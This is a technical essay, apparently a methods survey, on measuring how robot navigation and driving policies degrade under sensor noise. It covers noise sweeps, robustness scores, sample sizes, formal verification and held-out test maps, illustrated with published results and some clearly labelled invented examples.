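Each average in the table covers only five controllers. The paper prints the individual match scores, and an ordinary t-test on them finds no significant difference at the 5% level between observed noise and either alternative within a single task. When the two tasks are pooled, observed noise does better than no noise (p ≈ 0.01) and double noise (p ≈ 0.02).

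The order of the other two levels is much less certain. In light seeking, double noise averaged 5.4, slightly below no noise. Without the one jittering controller, double noise would have averaged 6.25 and scored above no noise.

The marks are also subjective. Jakobi and colleagues assigned them, and Husbands and Harvey had already argued in print that simulations need appropriate noise. A close match also does not mean that a controller is good. The only controller to score 10 for match, a light seeker, scored 5 for behaviour. Jakobi's later paper, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), dropped the comparison with simulation and counted a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably did its task.

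*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) supplies an objective score, which the team in 1995 doubted anyone could describe. Researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. A value near 1 means that an improvement in simulation usually goes with an improvement in reality. Researchers can then adjust the amount of noise to make the correlation as high as possible.

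The correlation between simulated and real results can depend heavily on how well the simulated conditions match the real ones. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation with real-robot results was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that mirrored the real tests. The two sets of simulations differed in much more than noise, so the higher correlation is not evidence for any particular noise level. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) checks both the overall correlation and whether each kind of disturbance causes the same pattern of failures in simulation as in reality.

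A more direct check is to add the same artificial noise to the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) does this with a boat that collects floating waste. One disturbance shifts the target's position in the camera image by up to five pixels, with a new shift for every frame. The researchers ran matched trials in simulation and on the water. If the simulated and real losses agree at one noise level, the simulated losses at nearby levels become more believable.

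### Multiples of the measured level

Testing at two or three times the measured noise allows for wear, bad weather and measurement errors, and adds only one or two noise levels to the test. But a pass at double noise shows only that the policy can handle at least twice the measured level. If it then fails at triple noise, its limit could be anywhere between the two.

More noise is not always a harder test. The jittering light seeker drove to the lamp at double the measured noise level but failed at the measured level, so a tester who tried only the higher level would have passed it. Every test should therefore include the clean condition and the measured level, even when the policy has succeeded with stronger noise.

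Jakobi later traced that failure to the extra noise being constant across trials, which let a controller depend on it and still score well. His remedy was to vary the noise level between trials during evolution, so that a controller relying on any single level would sometimes fail.

Summarising the 1995 experiment and an earlier one, Meeden advises that too much noise is better than too little when an exact match is impossible, because a learning program may exploit regularities that exist only in the simulator. The Khepera match scores support this advice for obstacle avoidance but not for light seeking.

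Meeden's own experiment found little difference between 5% and 10% noise. Khepera controllers learned to face a lamp in simulation at one of these noise levels, then trained further on the real robot. When the noise partly affected all the light sensors together, the average final score over ten trials was 0.795 at 5% noise and 0.770 at 10%. Without this shared noise, the scores were 0.763 and 0.757. Doubling the noise lowered the score by between 0.006 and 0.026 points, though the additional training on the real robot may have hidden a larger effect.

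### Raising the noise until the policy fails

*Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (Meijer, Pantic and colleagues, 2024) provides the most convincing argument for a long sweep. Its planner steers a simulated robot through three-dimensional scans of real rooms without building a map. The planner receives the distances to obstacles along many rays. A neural network proposes a direction, and a conventional safety layer pushes the robot away from anything close. The network has two versions, one without memory and one with recurrent memory.

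The noise was independent for each ray and proportional to its length, and it affected both the network and the safety layer. The table gives success rates in one of the scanned homes:

| Standard deviation, as a share of distance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| With memory | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

If Meijer and colleagues had stopped at 30% noise, their results would have shown no effect. Path lengths also stayed at about 4.8 metres up to 30% and rose only at 40%. The failure begins somewhere between 30% and 40%, and further tests at levels such as 35% could locate it.

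The paper does not explain the sudden drop, but range readings of zero or less may be the cause. A ray gives such a reading when its relative error is −100% or lower, which is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean when the standard deviation is 30%, and 2.5 when it is 40%. In a scan of 1,024 rays, the expected number of these readings therefore rises from 0.4 to 6. Each could place a false obstacle right at the robot, and the safety layer reacts most strongly to nearby obstacles. If this is the cause, discarding the impossible readings would move the failure to a higher noise level.

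Meijer and colleagues say that 30% is far above the error of modern distance sensors, but this margin applies only to noise proportional to distance. An error of 30% is 1.5 metres for a wall 5 metres away and just 6 cm for one 20 cm away, where accuracy matters most. A constant offset of 20 cm could be a harder test.

A much shorter sweep appears in Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*. Four simulated robots explore a corridor divided into 22 sectors. Two of the controllers use cameras and come from different evolutionary methods, called CEM and CMA-ES, while a third uses a laser scanner. The noise levels are 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range. These are the average numbers of sectors visited over 100 episodes:

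| Controller | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, CEM | 20.38 | 20.61 | 20.66 | 19.97 |
| Camera, CMA-ES | 19.44 | 18.65 | 15.58 | 9.81 |
| Laser scanner | 20.91 | 20.76 | 19.76 | 19.63 |

The sweep goes high enough to show the CMA-ES controller degrading, since it lost half its coverage. For the other two controllers, the sweep gives only a lower bound on the noise they can tolerate. They might keep working up to 50% noise or collapse at 20%. The planners of Meijer and colleagues collapsed one noise step after showing no loss.

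Díez and Aznar conclude that the CEM controller resists noise better than the laser scanner, and other measures favour it. The distance travelled fell from 162 to 126 metres with the scanner but hardly changed with the CEM controller. The sweep did not reach the noise levels at which the two fail, and those levels would not be directly comparable anyway, because 15% of a pixel's brightness range and 15% of a scanner's range are different disturbances.

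A noise sweep that does not make the learned policy fail can still be informative if it degrades another controller. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) raised the noise of a simulated laser scanner from a default of 0.3 metres to 1 metre, more than three times the robot's radius. Their learned policies remained successful among 20 moving obstacles, while two conventional planners deteriorated badly. The noise was evidently strong enough to matter for the task, although the level at which the learned policies would fail remains unknown. Comparing the noise with the robot's size is also more informative than giving a percentage.

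Some sweeps measure a different limit, the noise level at which learning fails. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds noise to 64 laser readings during both training and testing, and finds that agents barely improve at a noise level of 7.5%. A policy trained on clean readings might tolerate more or less noise.

An efficient sweep starts with the clean condition and the measured noise level, then doubles the noise until performance falls below a preset limit. Seven doublings take the noise from 1 cm to 1.28 m. The tester can then repeatedly halve the last interval to find the failure threshold. The safety margin is this threshold divided by the measured level.

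One natural limit is the noise level at which a policy performs only as well as one without the sensor. Under large offsets, the syringe policy of Pei and colleagues performed worse than a policy without the sensor.

If the policy never fails, the sweep should continue until the readings carry no information. For a range finder, that means replacing each reading with a random value from its whole range. In a grid world with K possible labels, where errors are equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones, it happens at

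$$p = \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With three labels (empty, wall and goal), an error rate of 67% makes all three equally likely whatever the cell contains. Above that rate, the readings become informative again, because a label then shows what the cell probably isn't. A policy that still succeeds at 67% does not need those labels to do the task.

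## How should the loss of performance be measured?

A noise sweep produces a degradation curve, which plots a policy's performance P(σ) against the noise level σ. The curve is the fullest record of the result, but researchers usually condense it into a single score, and their choice of score can affect which of two policies looks more robust.

### Four scores for one curve

The absolute loss L is the drop from the clean condition, and retention R is the share of clean performance that remains:

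$$L(\sigma) = P(0) - P(\sigma), \qquad R(\sigma) = \frac{P(\sigma)}{P(0)}$$

Each describes a single noise level. The normalized area under the curve is the average retention from zero noise up to the highest level tested, so a policy that loses nothing scores 1:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}\,P(0)}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} P(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

The failure threshold is the lowest tested level at which performance falls below a limit c:

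$$\sigma_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\sigma : P(\sigma) < c\}$$

The following invented results are for two policies that steer with a noisy range finder.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 cm | 95, 90, 78, 56, 30% | 60, 58, 54, 49, 42% | A up to 30 cm |
| Absolute loss at 40 cm | 65 points | 18 points | B |
| Retention at 40 cm | 0.32 | 0.70 | B |
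| Normalized area | 0.75 | 0.88 | B |
| Failure threshold, limit of 50% success | 40 cm | 30 cm | A |
| Failure threshold, limit of 80% of clean success | 30 cm | 40 cm | B |

Policy A reaches its goal more often than policy B at every noise level except the highest, but B does better on four of the five scores. Those four compare each policy with its own performance without noise. A does better only on the fifth, which uses the same limit for both policies.

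Absolute loss also treats a fall from 90% to 80% the same as a fall from 20% to 10%, although the second policy has lost half its successes. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, criticizes absolute loss for this and combines retention with the accuracy that remains under disturbance. A combined score still needs the raw figures beside it, because a reader can't tell from the score which part changed.

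The normalized area depends on where the sweep stops, and it gives every noise level equal weight. If the real sensor has an error of 5 cm, most of the area in the example comes from conditions the robot will rarely meet. The failure threshold avoids this problem but is sensitive to chance. A policy with a true success rate of 55% has a 13% chance of scoring below 50% in 100 episodes, so a tester should rerun the noise levels near an apparent threshold with more episodes.

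### A weak policy has little to lose

The CARLA results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed contain a real example, though with changes in weather and lighting instead of sensor noise. Under the hardest changes, the return of a method called DrQ fell from about 38 to 23, a loss of 40%. The return of another method, SRM, fell from about 92 to 45, a loss of 51%. DrQ lost a smaller share of its return, but SRM still earned almost twice as much under those changes. Wibowo and colleagues keep the raw scores in their tables for this reason.

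Relative scores can even rank a model last when it is the most accurate under faults. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a quantity from other sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband. These models are not controllers, but relative scores are calculated the same way for both. ModernTCN's typical error rose from 2.4 beats per minute with clean sensors to an average of 5.3 across the sensor faults, while PatchTSMixer's rose from 9.3 to 10.3. By relative increase in error, PatchTSMixer was the best of nine models and ModernTCN the worst, even though ModernTCN's average error under sensor faults was lower than PatchTSMixer's error with clean sensors.

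Brandt and colleagues therefore also divide each model's error under faults by the error of always guessing the average, which here is about 23 beats per minute. This gives 0.23 for ModernTCN and 0.45 for PatchTSMixer, which puts them in the right order. For navigation, the natural reference is a policy that acts at random:

$$S(\sigma) = \frac{P(\sigma) - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}$$

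This score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for a policy that always succeeds. The denominator is the same for all policies on the same maps, so a poor clean result cannot improve a policy's score.

Some researchers see it as an advantage that retention is independent of absolute performance. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses retention to compare models and datasets with different accuracies. In its results, however, retention tended to rise with accuracy, so weak models do not always look robust. A tester with enough models can allow for such a trend. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes effective robustness, which measures how far a model lies above a line fitted to the clean and disturbed accuracies of many models. Few navigation studies train enough policies to fit such a line.

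NavTrust's Performance Retention Score averages retention over K corruptions:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}$$

Here m is either the success rate or SPL (success weighted by path length), m₀ is its clean value, and mₖ is its value under corruption k. Jiang and colleagues warn that the score saturates for agents near the performance floor, and they also report the absolute figures.

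Retention is also less certain for weak agents, because it divides by a small number. Suppose one agent falls from 80% to 60% and another from 20% to 15%, each measured over 100 episodes per condition. Both have a retention of 0.75, but the standard error is 0.07 for the first agent and 0.23 for the second.

An average over corruptions can hide one that disables the policy. Brandt and colleagues check for this with a worst-case score, the lowest severity at which any single fault makes a model no better than guessing the average. When an XGBoost model estimated tyre temperature, its error rose by only 19% on average. But one fault in one sensor, even at the lowest severity tested, made the model no better than guessing the average temperature.

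### A policy that was worse but scored better

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor thesis from Delft University of Technology, illustrates a pitfall in testing learned controllers under noise. It uses two tasks, driving in Highway-env and CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The thesis compares standard PPO with a recurrent version that has a memory, a version trained with noise, and a version that combines memory and noise training. Rodić trained each version five times, for 100,000 steps each time, then tested every trained policy for 100 episodes at each noise level, adding independent Gaussian noise to all the readings.

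The table shows the average return of the recurrent policy minus that of standard PPO. The thesis does not list the difference without noise for Highway-env, but its graph shows that the recurrent policy starts lower there too.

| Noise σ | CartPole | Highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | – |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

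On CartPole, the recurrent policy had the highest normalized area of the four versions, even though its average return over the whole noise range was about 99 points lower than standard PPO's. Standard PPO fell from nearly 500 to about 160, so the recurrent policy must have scored roughly 270 without noise and 290 at the highest noise level. Its normalized area was high because its returns ended about where they began and were divided by 270 instead of 500.

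Which policy is better depends on how noisy the sensor is. By linear interpolation between the measured points, the recurrent policy's return overtakes standard PPO's at about σ = 0.33 on CartPole and 0.28 on Highway-env. CartPole's readings include the pole's angle in radians, so noise of 0.33 means a typical error of 19 degrees in a task that ends when the pole tilts by more than 12. With any reasonable sensor, standard PPO would be better on CartPole. If the sweep had stopped at 0.3, the recurrent policy would have had the lower return there at every noise level.

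The thesis's conclusion that the version trained with noise has the best area on both tasks contradicts its results section. The formula for calculating the area from separate noise levels also contains an extra factor, the step between levels, which would cap the score at 0.1. The thesis reports areas around 0.8, so the actual calculation must have left this factor out. Anyone reusing the score should start from the integral.

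### How each episode ends

The success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose noise reduces the success rate of two cars from 90% to 60%. One crashes in 35% of episodes and runs out of time in 5%, while the other crashes in 5% and runs out of time in 35%. The second car is much safer, even though both have the same success rate.

A tester should give every episode exactly one outcome (success, collision, leaving the road, wrong goal or timeout) and plot a curve for each outcome. Wrong goals need their own category because the agent may drive smoothly and efficiently to the wrong object. That failure suggests a problem with recognition, whereas a collision more likely suggests a problem with distance measurement or steering.

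A log of the actions helps to distinguish between the several possible causes of a timeout. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, found policies for a small wheeled robot that sometimes alternated endlessly between left and right turns. In one case, placing another obstacle nearby changed the readings enough to free the robot. Sensor noise could have the same effect, which is one way a policy can do better with a little noise than without it and have a retention above 1.

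Path length adds information that success rates don't include. Under NavTrust's depth corruptions, the agents ETPNav and WMNav both retained 0.87 of their clean success rate. But ETPNav retained only 0.79 of its SPL (success weighted by path length), compared with 0.86 for WMNav, so its routes had become less efficient.

If noise makes an agent fail on all the long routes, the average path length of its successful episodes falls even if the agent is no more efficient. A fair comparison uses only episodes in which the agent succeeded both with and without noise.

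A slower car can crash in fewer episodes because it covers less distance. A car that drives 1 km per episode and crashes in 10% of episodes has 0.1 crashes per kilometre. If noise slows it to 200 metres per episode and it crashes in 5% of episodes, the crash rate per episode has halved, but the rate per kilometre has risen to 0.25. Reporting both rates, along with average speed, helps readers avoid mistaking a car that barely moves for a safe one.

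### How many episodes and training runs

If a fraction p of n independent episodes end in a crash, the standard error of the crash rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A crash rate of 10% measured over 125 episodes has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 125), or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from roughly 5% to 15%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many episodes.

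When there are no crashes, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. The tester can instead find the crash rate p at which n episodes would all be free of crashes only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 125 episodes without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of 2.4%.

These calculations apply to one trained policy. Training the same program again with a different random seed, the number that determines its random choices, produces a different policy that may cope with noise better or worse. A claim about a training method must include this variation. With K training runs and n test episodes for each, the standard error of the average success rate is approximately

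$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true success rates between runs. Suppose p is 80% and τ is 8 points:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.8 points |

Doubling the number of training runs reduces the standard error considerably, whereas running ten times as many episodes barely changes it. Treating the 500 episodes in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 1.8 points, less than half the correct figure. If the question is whether one particular controller is fit for use, however, only the variation between its episodes matters.

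Comparing two policies on the same episodes reduces the uncertainty. Both policies get the same maps, starting positions and noise seeds, so neither can benefit from an easier set. Only episodes in which one policy succeeds and the other fails then contribute to the difference. If A alone succeeds in b episodes and B alone in c, the difference between their success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

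$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose controller A succeeds in 160 of 200 episodes and controller B in 140, a difference of 10 percentage points. If they ran on separate sets of episodes, the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points. If they ran on the same episodes, and only A succeeded in 26 of them and only B in 6, it would be 2.7 points.

In a closed-loop test, policies that share a noise seed soon take different actions and reach different places. The noise should therefore come from its own random number generator, with a fixed draw for each sensor at each step. Otherwise, one extra random event in the simulator would shift all the later noise. The tester can also multiply the same draws by each noise level, which removes some of the random variation from the degradation curve.

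Rodić paired the policies by training seed and noise level and found significant differences at every level in the table above. But sharing a training seed does very little to match two networks when only one has a memory, because their weights differ in number and arrangement. Pairing the policies by shared test episodes is more useful.

Bootstrapping is a common way to calculate a confidence interval across training runs. A program draws runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as that set contains. It then recalculates the score from the drawn runs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For a degradation curve, each draw should take a run's results at all noise levels together, because they come from the same policy.

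This method needs enough runs to give reliable intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) checked such intervals against a set of 200 runs. They were too narrow with three runs per task, but ten runs per task worked well for scores that combined several tasks. Intervals from a small number of runs are less reliable for a single task.

Current studies often use fewer than ten training runs. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) studied exploration in MiniGrid and other tasks using five runs, with bootstrap intervals around the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. Outliers have little effect on this average, but in a noise test an outlier may be the important result. If one run in five produces a policy that collapses under noise, the report should show that run separately.

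### What sampling cannot show

Random tests estimate how often a policy fails, but they can easily miss a rare failure. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 episodes without a crash. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) tested a learned driving policy with 240 laser readings over 200 steps, so each episode had 48,000 separate noise values. Some combinations of these values made phantom objects appear, which could cause the car to brake or hit another vehicle. In the paper's experiments, plain random sampling was unreliable for rare outcomes and sometimes found none.

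Formal verification takes a different approach and tries to prove that a policy never takes a certain action for any input in a given set. For sensor noise, the set contains every observation o′ in which no reading differs from the true observation o by more than ε:

$$|o'_i - o_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every reading } i$$

The tester gives this condition and a description of the forbidden action to a program such as Marabou. Marabou translates the network into equations. The weighted sums are linear, and each standard ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, x), becomes a choice between two linear cases. The program then searches for an input that satisfies the condition and produces the forbidden action. If it finds one, it reports "SAT" and returns the input as a counterexample. A result of "UNSAT" means no such input exists, so no error up to ε in any combination of readings can cause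 that action.

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a policy that successfully parked a car in CARLA in 96% of attempts. The policy received 61 laser readings and some vehicle signals, stacked over five frames. They chose three situations with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous actions for each, such as accelerating hard to the left between two parked vehicles. Without noise, the policy took none of the six dangerous actions.

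They then checked 1,000 noisy versions of each situation at every noise level. With Gaussian noise, the car accelerated hard to the left in up to 11% of cases. As the noise grew further, this dangerous action became rarer because the car more often stood still. Bellotti and colleagues count standing still as safe, since the car could then ask the driver to take over. They show these cases separately, so readers can see when the car avoided danger by not moving.

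Each noisy check used one randomly drawn input, so the checks do not prove that the policy is safe for all errors up to a given size. When every input value is fixed, Marabou gives the same result as running the network once. A proof would need a range for each of the 61 readings in all five frames, and Bellotti and colleagues leave input ranges to future work.

Amir and colleagues tested ranges of sensor readings. They trained 780 policies for a wheeled robot, all with success rates of at least 96% in training. The networks were small, with nine inputs and two layers of 16 units. One check covered the range of readings for an obstacle close ahead and free space to the side. The verification tool Marabou searched all readings in that range for one that would make the robot drive forward. Of the 780 policies, 752 could cause a collision in a single step. When the researchers also checked for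 three kinds of endless turning, 778 policies failed at least one check. In tests on a real robot, policies that failed these checks did collide or get stuck.

A faster search, which followed the network's gradients towards a collision, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations and could not prove that any policy was safe. Counterexamples from verification show that failures are possible, but not that they are likely. Policies with success rates above 96% clearly didn't meet these inputs often, so crash rates still have to be estimated by random testing.

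Proofs also become much harder over several steps. Checking a single step usually took seconds, but checking a full 12-step turn usually took hours, and 9.6% of all checks ran out of time. Other methods cover longer journeys by calculating every state the vehicle could reach under bounded sensor errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for a taxiing aircraft and a rover with a neural controller. But the bound must be sound, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a bound chosen by hand cannot support a formal guarantee about the real system.

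A third approach gives a guaranteed minimum for the average return. *CROP* (2021) calculated such minimums for driving in the Highway environment, and the returns under deliberate attacks stayed above them. The guarantee covers a smoothed policy, which adds its own Gaussian noise to the observations, so a tester must deploy that version to benefit from it. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the method to scores that also penalize variable returns. They limit the total size of the errors δ over all T steps of an episode, which for the usual measure of length means

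$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\delta_T\|^2} \le \varepsilon$$

This limit can be much stricter than it looks. Over 200 steps, independent noise of σ = 0.1 on four readings has a typical total size of 0.1 × √(4 × 200), or about 2.8. A guarantee for ε = 1 would therefore not cover this noise, even though 1 is ten times the typical error in a single reading.

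## Which noise and which environments must be kept out of training?

A noise test on the training maps shows how well a policy handles bad readings in places where it was trained. If the policy will have to work elsewhere, the test also needs held-out environments, which were not used in training. The tester also has to keep the test faults out of training to show that the policy can handle unforeseen ones. If the claim is that training has prepared the policy for a known fault, the tester can include that fault in training but should say so.

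### Four tests instead of two

The basic design tests a policy on familiar and held-out maps, each with and without noise. These success rates are invented:

| Maps | Clean | Noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Held-out | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

A tester who adds noise only on familiar maps finds a loss of 10 points. A tester who tries new maps only without noise finds a loss of 15. If the two losses simply added up, the policy would succeed in 70% of episodes on noisy held-out maps, but it succeeds in 50%. The missing 20 points are an interaction, the difference between the two losses to noise:

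$$I = \left[P_{\text{held-out}}(0) - P_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)\right] - \left[P_{\text{familiar}}(0) - P_{\text{familiar}}(\sigma)\right] = 30 - 10 = 20$$

Neither test alone reveals it, because the calculation needs all four results.

A policy may pass a noise test because it has memorised the training maps. Moves in MiniGrid are deterministic, so on a single map with a fixed start, a policy with memory can learn a list of moves, such as six steps forward, a left turn and four more steps. Sensor noise doesn't change the list, so the policy would pass every noise test on that map. It would fail on any map that needs a different list.

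The interaction can also arise because the policy is closer to failing on held-out maps even without noise. On familiar maps, the policy in the example has 19 successes for every failure without noise and 5.7 with it, so noise divides the odds of success by 3.4. On held-out maps, the odds are 4 without noise and 1 with it, so noise divides them by 4. Measured this way, noise is only slightly more harmful on held-out maps, though it causes many more failures there. The extra 20 points lost on those maps still matter to anyone who wants to use the policy, but they don't prove that it had memorised anything.

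An interaction is harder to measure than a single success rate because it combines the errors of four results. With 100 independent episodes in each of the four tests, the standard error in the example is 7.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. Running the same episodes with and without noise usually narrows this interval.

The number of maps also matters. If a policy's true success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points across maps, its average over ten maps has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, no matter how many episodes the tester runs on each.

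### Splitting by layout

Held-out maps should differ from the training maps in layout, not only in where the agent starts. On an open board of 5 × 5 cells, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a goal and a cell of deadly lava. If a tester draws 1,000 of these boards at random for training and tests on the rest, about 81% of the test boards will have the same goal and lava positions as some training board, and only the agent's start cell will be new. If the agent walked through that start cell while training on the matching board, it has already met the exact situation. A stricter split puts all boards with the same goal and lava positions in the same set, either training or test.

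*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this sort in 5 × 5 lava worlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava, and had 50 steps. In the harder of two versions, it saw only the cells around it and uncovered the board as it moved. Training and test boards came from the same random distribution but did not overlap. The team trained DQN agents until they stopped improving, then ran them on new boards. Agents trained on 1,000 boards still walked into lava on some of the new ones.

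Averaging nine separately trained networks made this rarer, as did adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be fatal. With more than 100 training boards, however, the agents with the classifier solved fewer new boards than plain DQN, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves. Kenton and colleagues also cite earlier work on similar grid worlds, where 10,000 training environments were enough for perfect performance on new ones.

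None of these tests included sensor noise. If a tester had run the DQN agents only on new boards with noisy readings, all the deaths would have looked like the effect of noise. Testing on held-out maps without noise separates the effect of noise from the effect of unfamiliar maps.

Images of real places need similar care, because two photographs taken a step apart are nearly identical. In *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020) took 24,896 photographs of an office and divided them into a training half and a test half. They kept neighbouring pictures together, which keeps near-copies of the training images out of the test. Both halves still show the same office, so the agent is tested on new images of a familiar environment.

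### A separate set for choosing the policy

Developers usually save several versions of a policy during training and keep the best. If they use the test maps to choose the best version, its score on those maps will be too high. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each is tested on its own 100 episodes. The standard error of each score is 4 points, and the best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen version will typically score about 86%, six points above its true rate, through luck.

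The remedy is to divide the maps into three sets: one for training, one for choosing between versions and settings, and one for the final test. The same precaution applies to noise. If a developer keeps the version that scores best with missing lidar readings, that fault has influenced the policy, even though it never appeared in training.

Public test suites gradually become less useful in this way. Once researchers have compared many methods on the same few maps, the methods they keep are partly those that happen to suit those maps.

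### Larger maps and different structures

The easiest held-out environments are new maps from the same generator as the training maps. Maps of a different size or structure are a harder test. For example, the survey of experiments by Wibowo and colleagues includes RL², a method for agents that adapt through memory, which was trained on 5 × 5 mazes and tested on both new 5 × 5 mazes and 9 × 9 mazes.

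Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a change of structure can matter. They trained agents in MiniGrid on 15 × 15 rooms with up to 60 randomly placed blocks. The agents had a memory and saw 5 × 5 cells at a time. The four training methods differed in how they chose the next room:

- DR draws rooms at random.
- PLR returns to rooms where the agent still seems to have much to learn.
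- ACCEL does the same and also edits those rooms.
- PATH, Liu and Chen's own method, starts with an empty room and adds blocks each time the agent masters the current one.

The first test used 1,000 new random rooms. The second used a fixed suite of ten hand-made maps from 2021, including labyrinths and grids of small rooms joined by doors. These are the average success rates over five training runs, in per cent, with two of the ten maps shown separately:

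| Method | Random rooms | Hand-made maps | Sixteen rooms, fewer doors | Second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 95.0 | 66 | 42 | 23 |
| PLR | 97.7 | 79 | 61 | 59 |
| ACCEL | 97.6 | 84 | 28 | 100 |
| PATH | 99.4 | 98 | 87 | 100 |

The best and worst methods are four points apart in the random rooms and 32 points apart on the hand-made maps. A tester who used only the random rooms would have concluded that all four methods generalize well.

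The average for a hand-made map can hide large differences between training runs. On one labyrinth, DR had a success rate of 60% with a standard error of 24 percentage points. Five runs would give those figures if three always solved the labyrinth and two never did.

The kind of structural change also affects which method does best. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) trained MiniGrid agents to cross an empty grid, then tested them with obstacles added. During training, some agents received an extra reward for varying their actions, and others received one mainly for visiting many different places. The agents rewarded for visiting many places did clearly better when large walls blocked parts of the grid, but those rewarded for varied actions had a slight advantage when small obstacles were scattered over it.

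### New roads in CARLA

Driving policies can fail almost completely on new road layouts. RL-ViGen, a benchmark from 2023, trained policies on motorways in CARLA and tested them on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. It also tested them under changed weather and lighting. Wibowo and colleagues put these returns beside the returns in training, which they read off published graphs and which are therefore approximate:

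| Method | Training | Hardest weather and lighting | New road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 45 | 13 |
| SVEA | 90 | 22 | 3.3 |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 22 | 12 |
| CURL | 87 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| SGQN | 49 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| DrQ | 38 | 23 | 16 |

Every method except DrQ lost more than 80% of its return on the new layouts. DrQ was the weakest in training but had the highest return on the new layouts, although that return was still poor, at 16. Neither the weather nor the road layout is sensor noise, so these figures belong in the clean half of the design.

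They also show a limit of the design, because noise can't lower a weak policy's return by much. Suppose noise reduced SVEA's return from 90 to 50 on the motorway and from 3.3 to 1 on the new roads. The interaction would be about −38 because the policy could not drive on the new roads even without noise, so it would not be evidence that noise matters less there. The comparison is only informative if the policy still performs reasonably well on the held-out maps without noise. For many policies, this means testing first on new maps of the same type and leaving changes of size and structure for a separate test.

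### What training on the test noise changes

A policy that trains with noisy readings can learn to trust them less. Suppose the distance x to the nearest wall varies around an average μ with variance v, and each reading o has an independent error with variance σ². For a policy without memory, the most accurate linear estimate of the distance is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + k(o-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

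With exact readings, k is 1 and the estimate equals the reading. The noisier the readings, the closer the best estimate stays to the average. If the noise in the test has variance s², which may differ from the noise in training, the estimate has a mean squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{x}-x)^2\right] = (1-k)^2 v + k^2 s^2$$

The first term is the cost of distrusting the reading, and the second is the noise that still gets through. With a standard deviation of 1 metre in the true distances, training noise of 50 cm gives k = 0.8. The typical errors are then:

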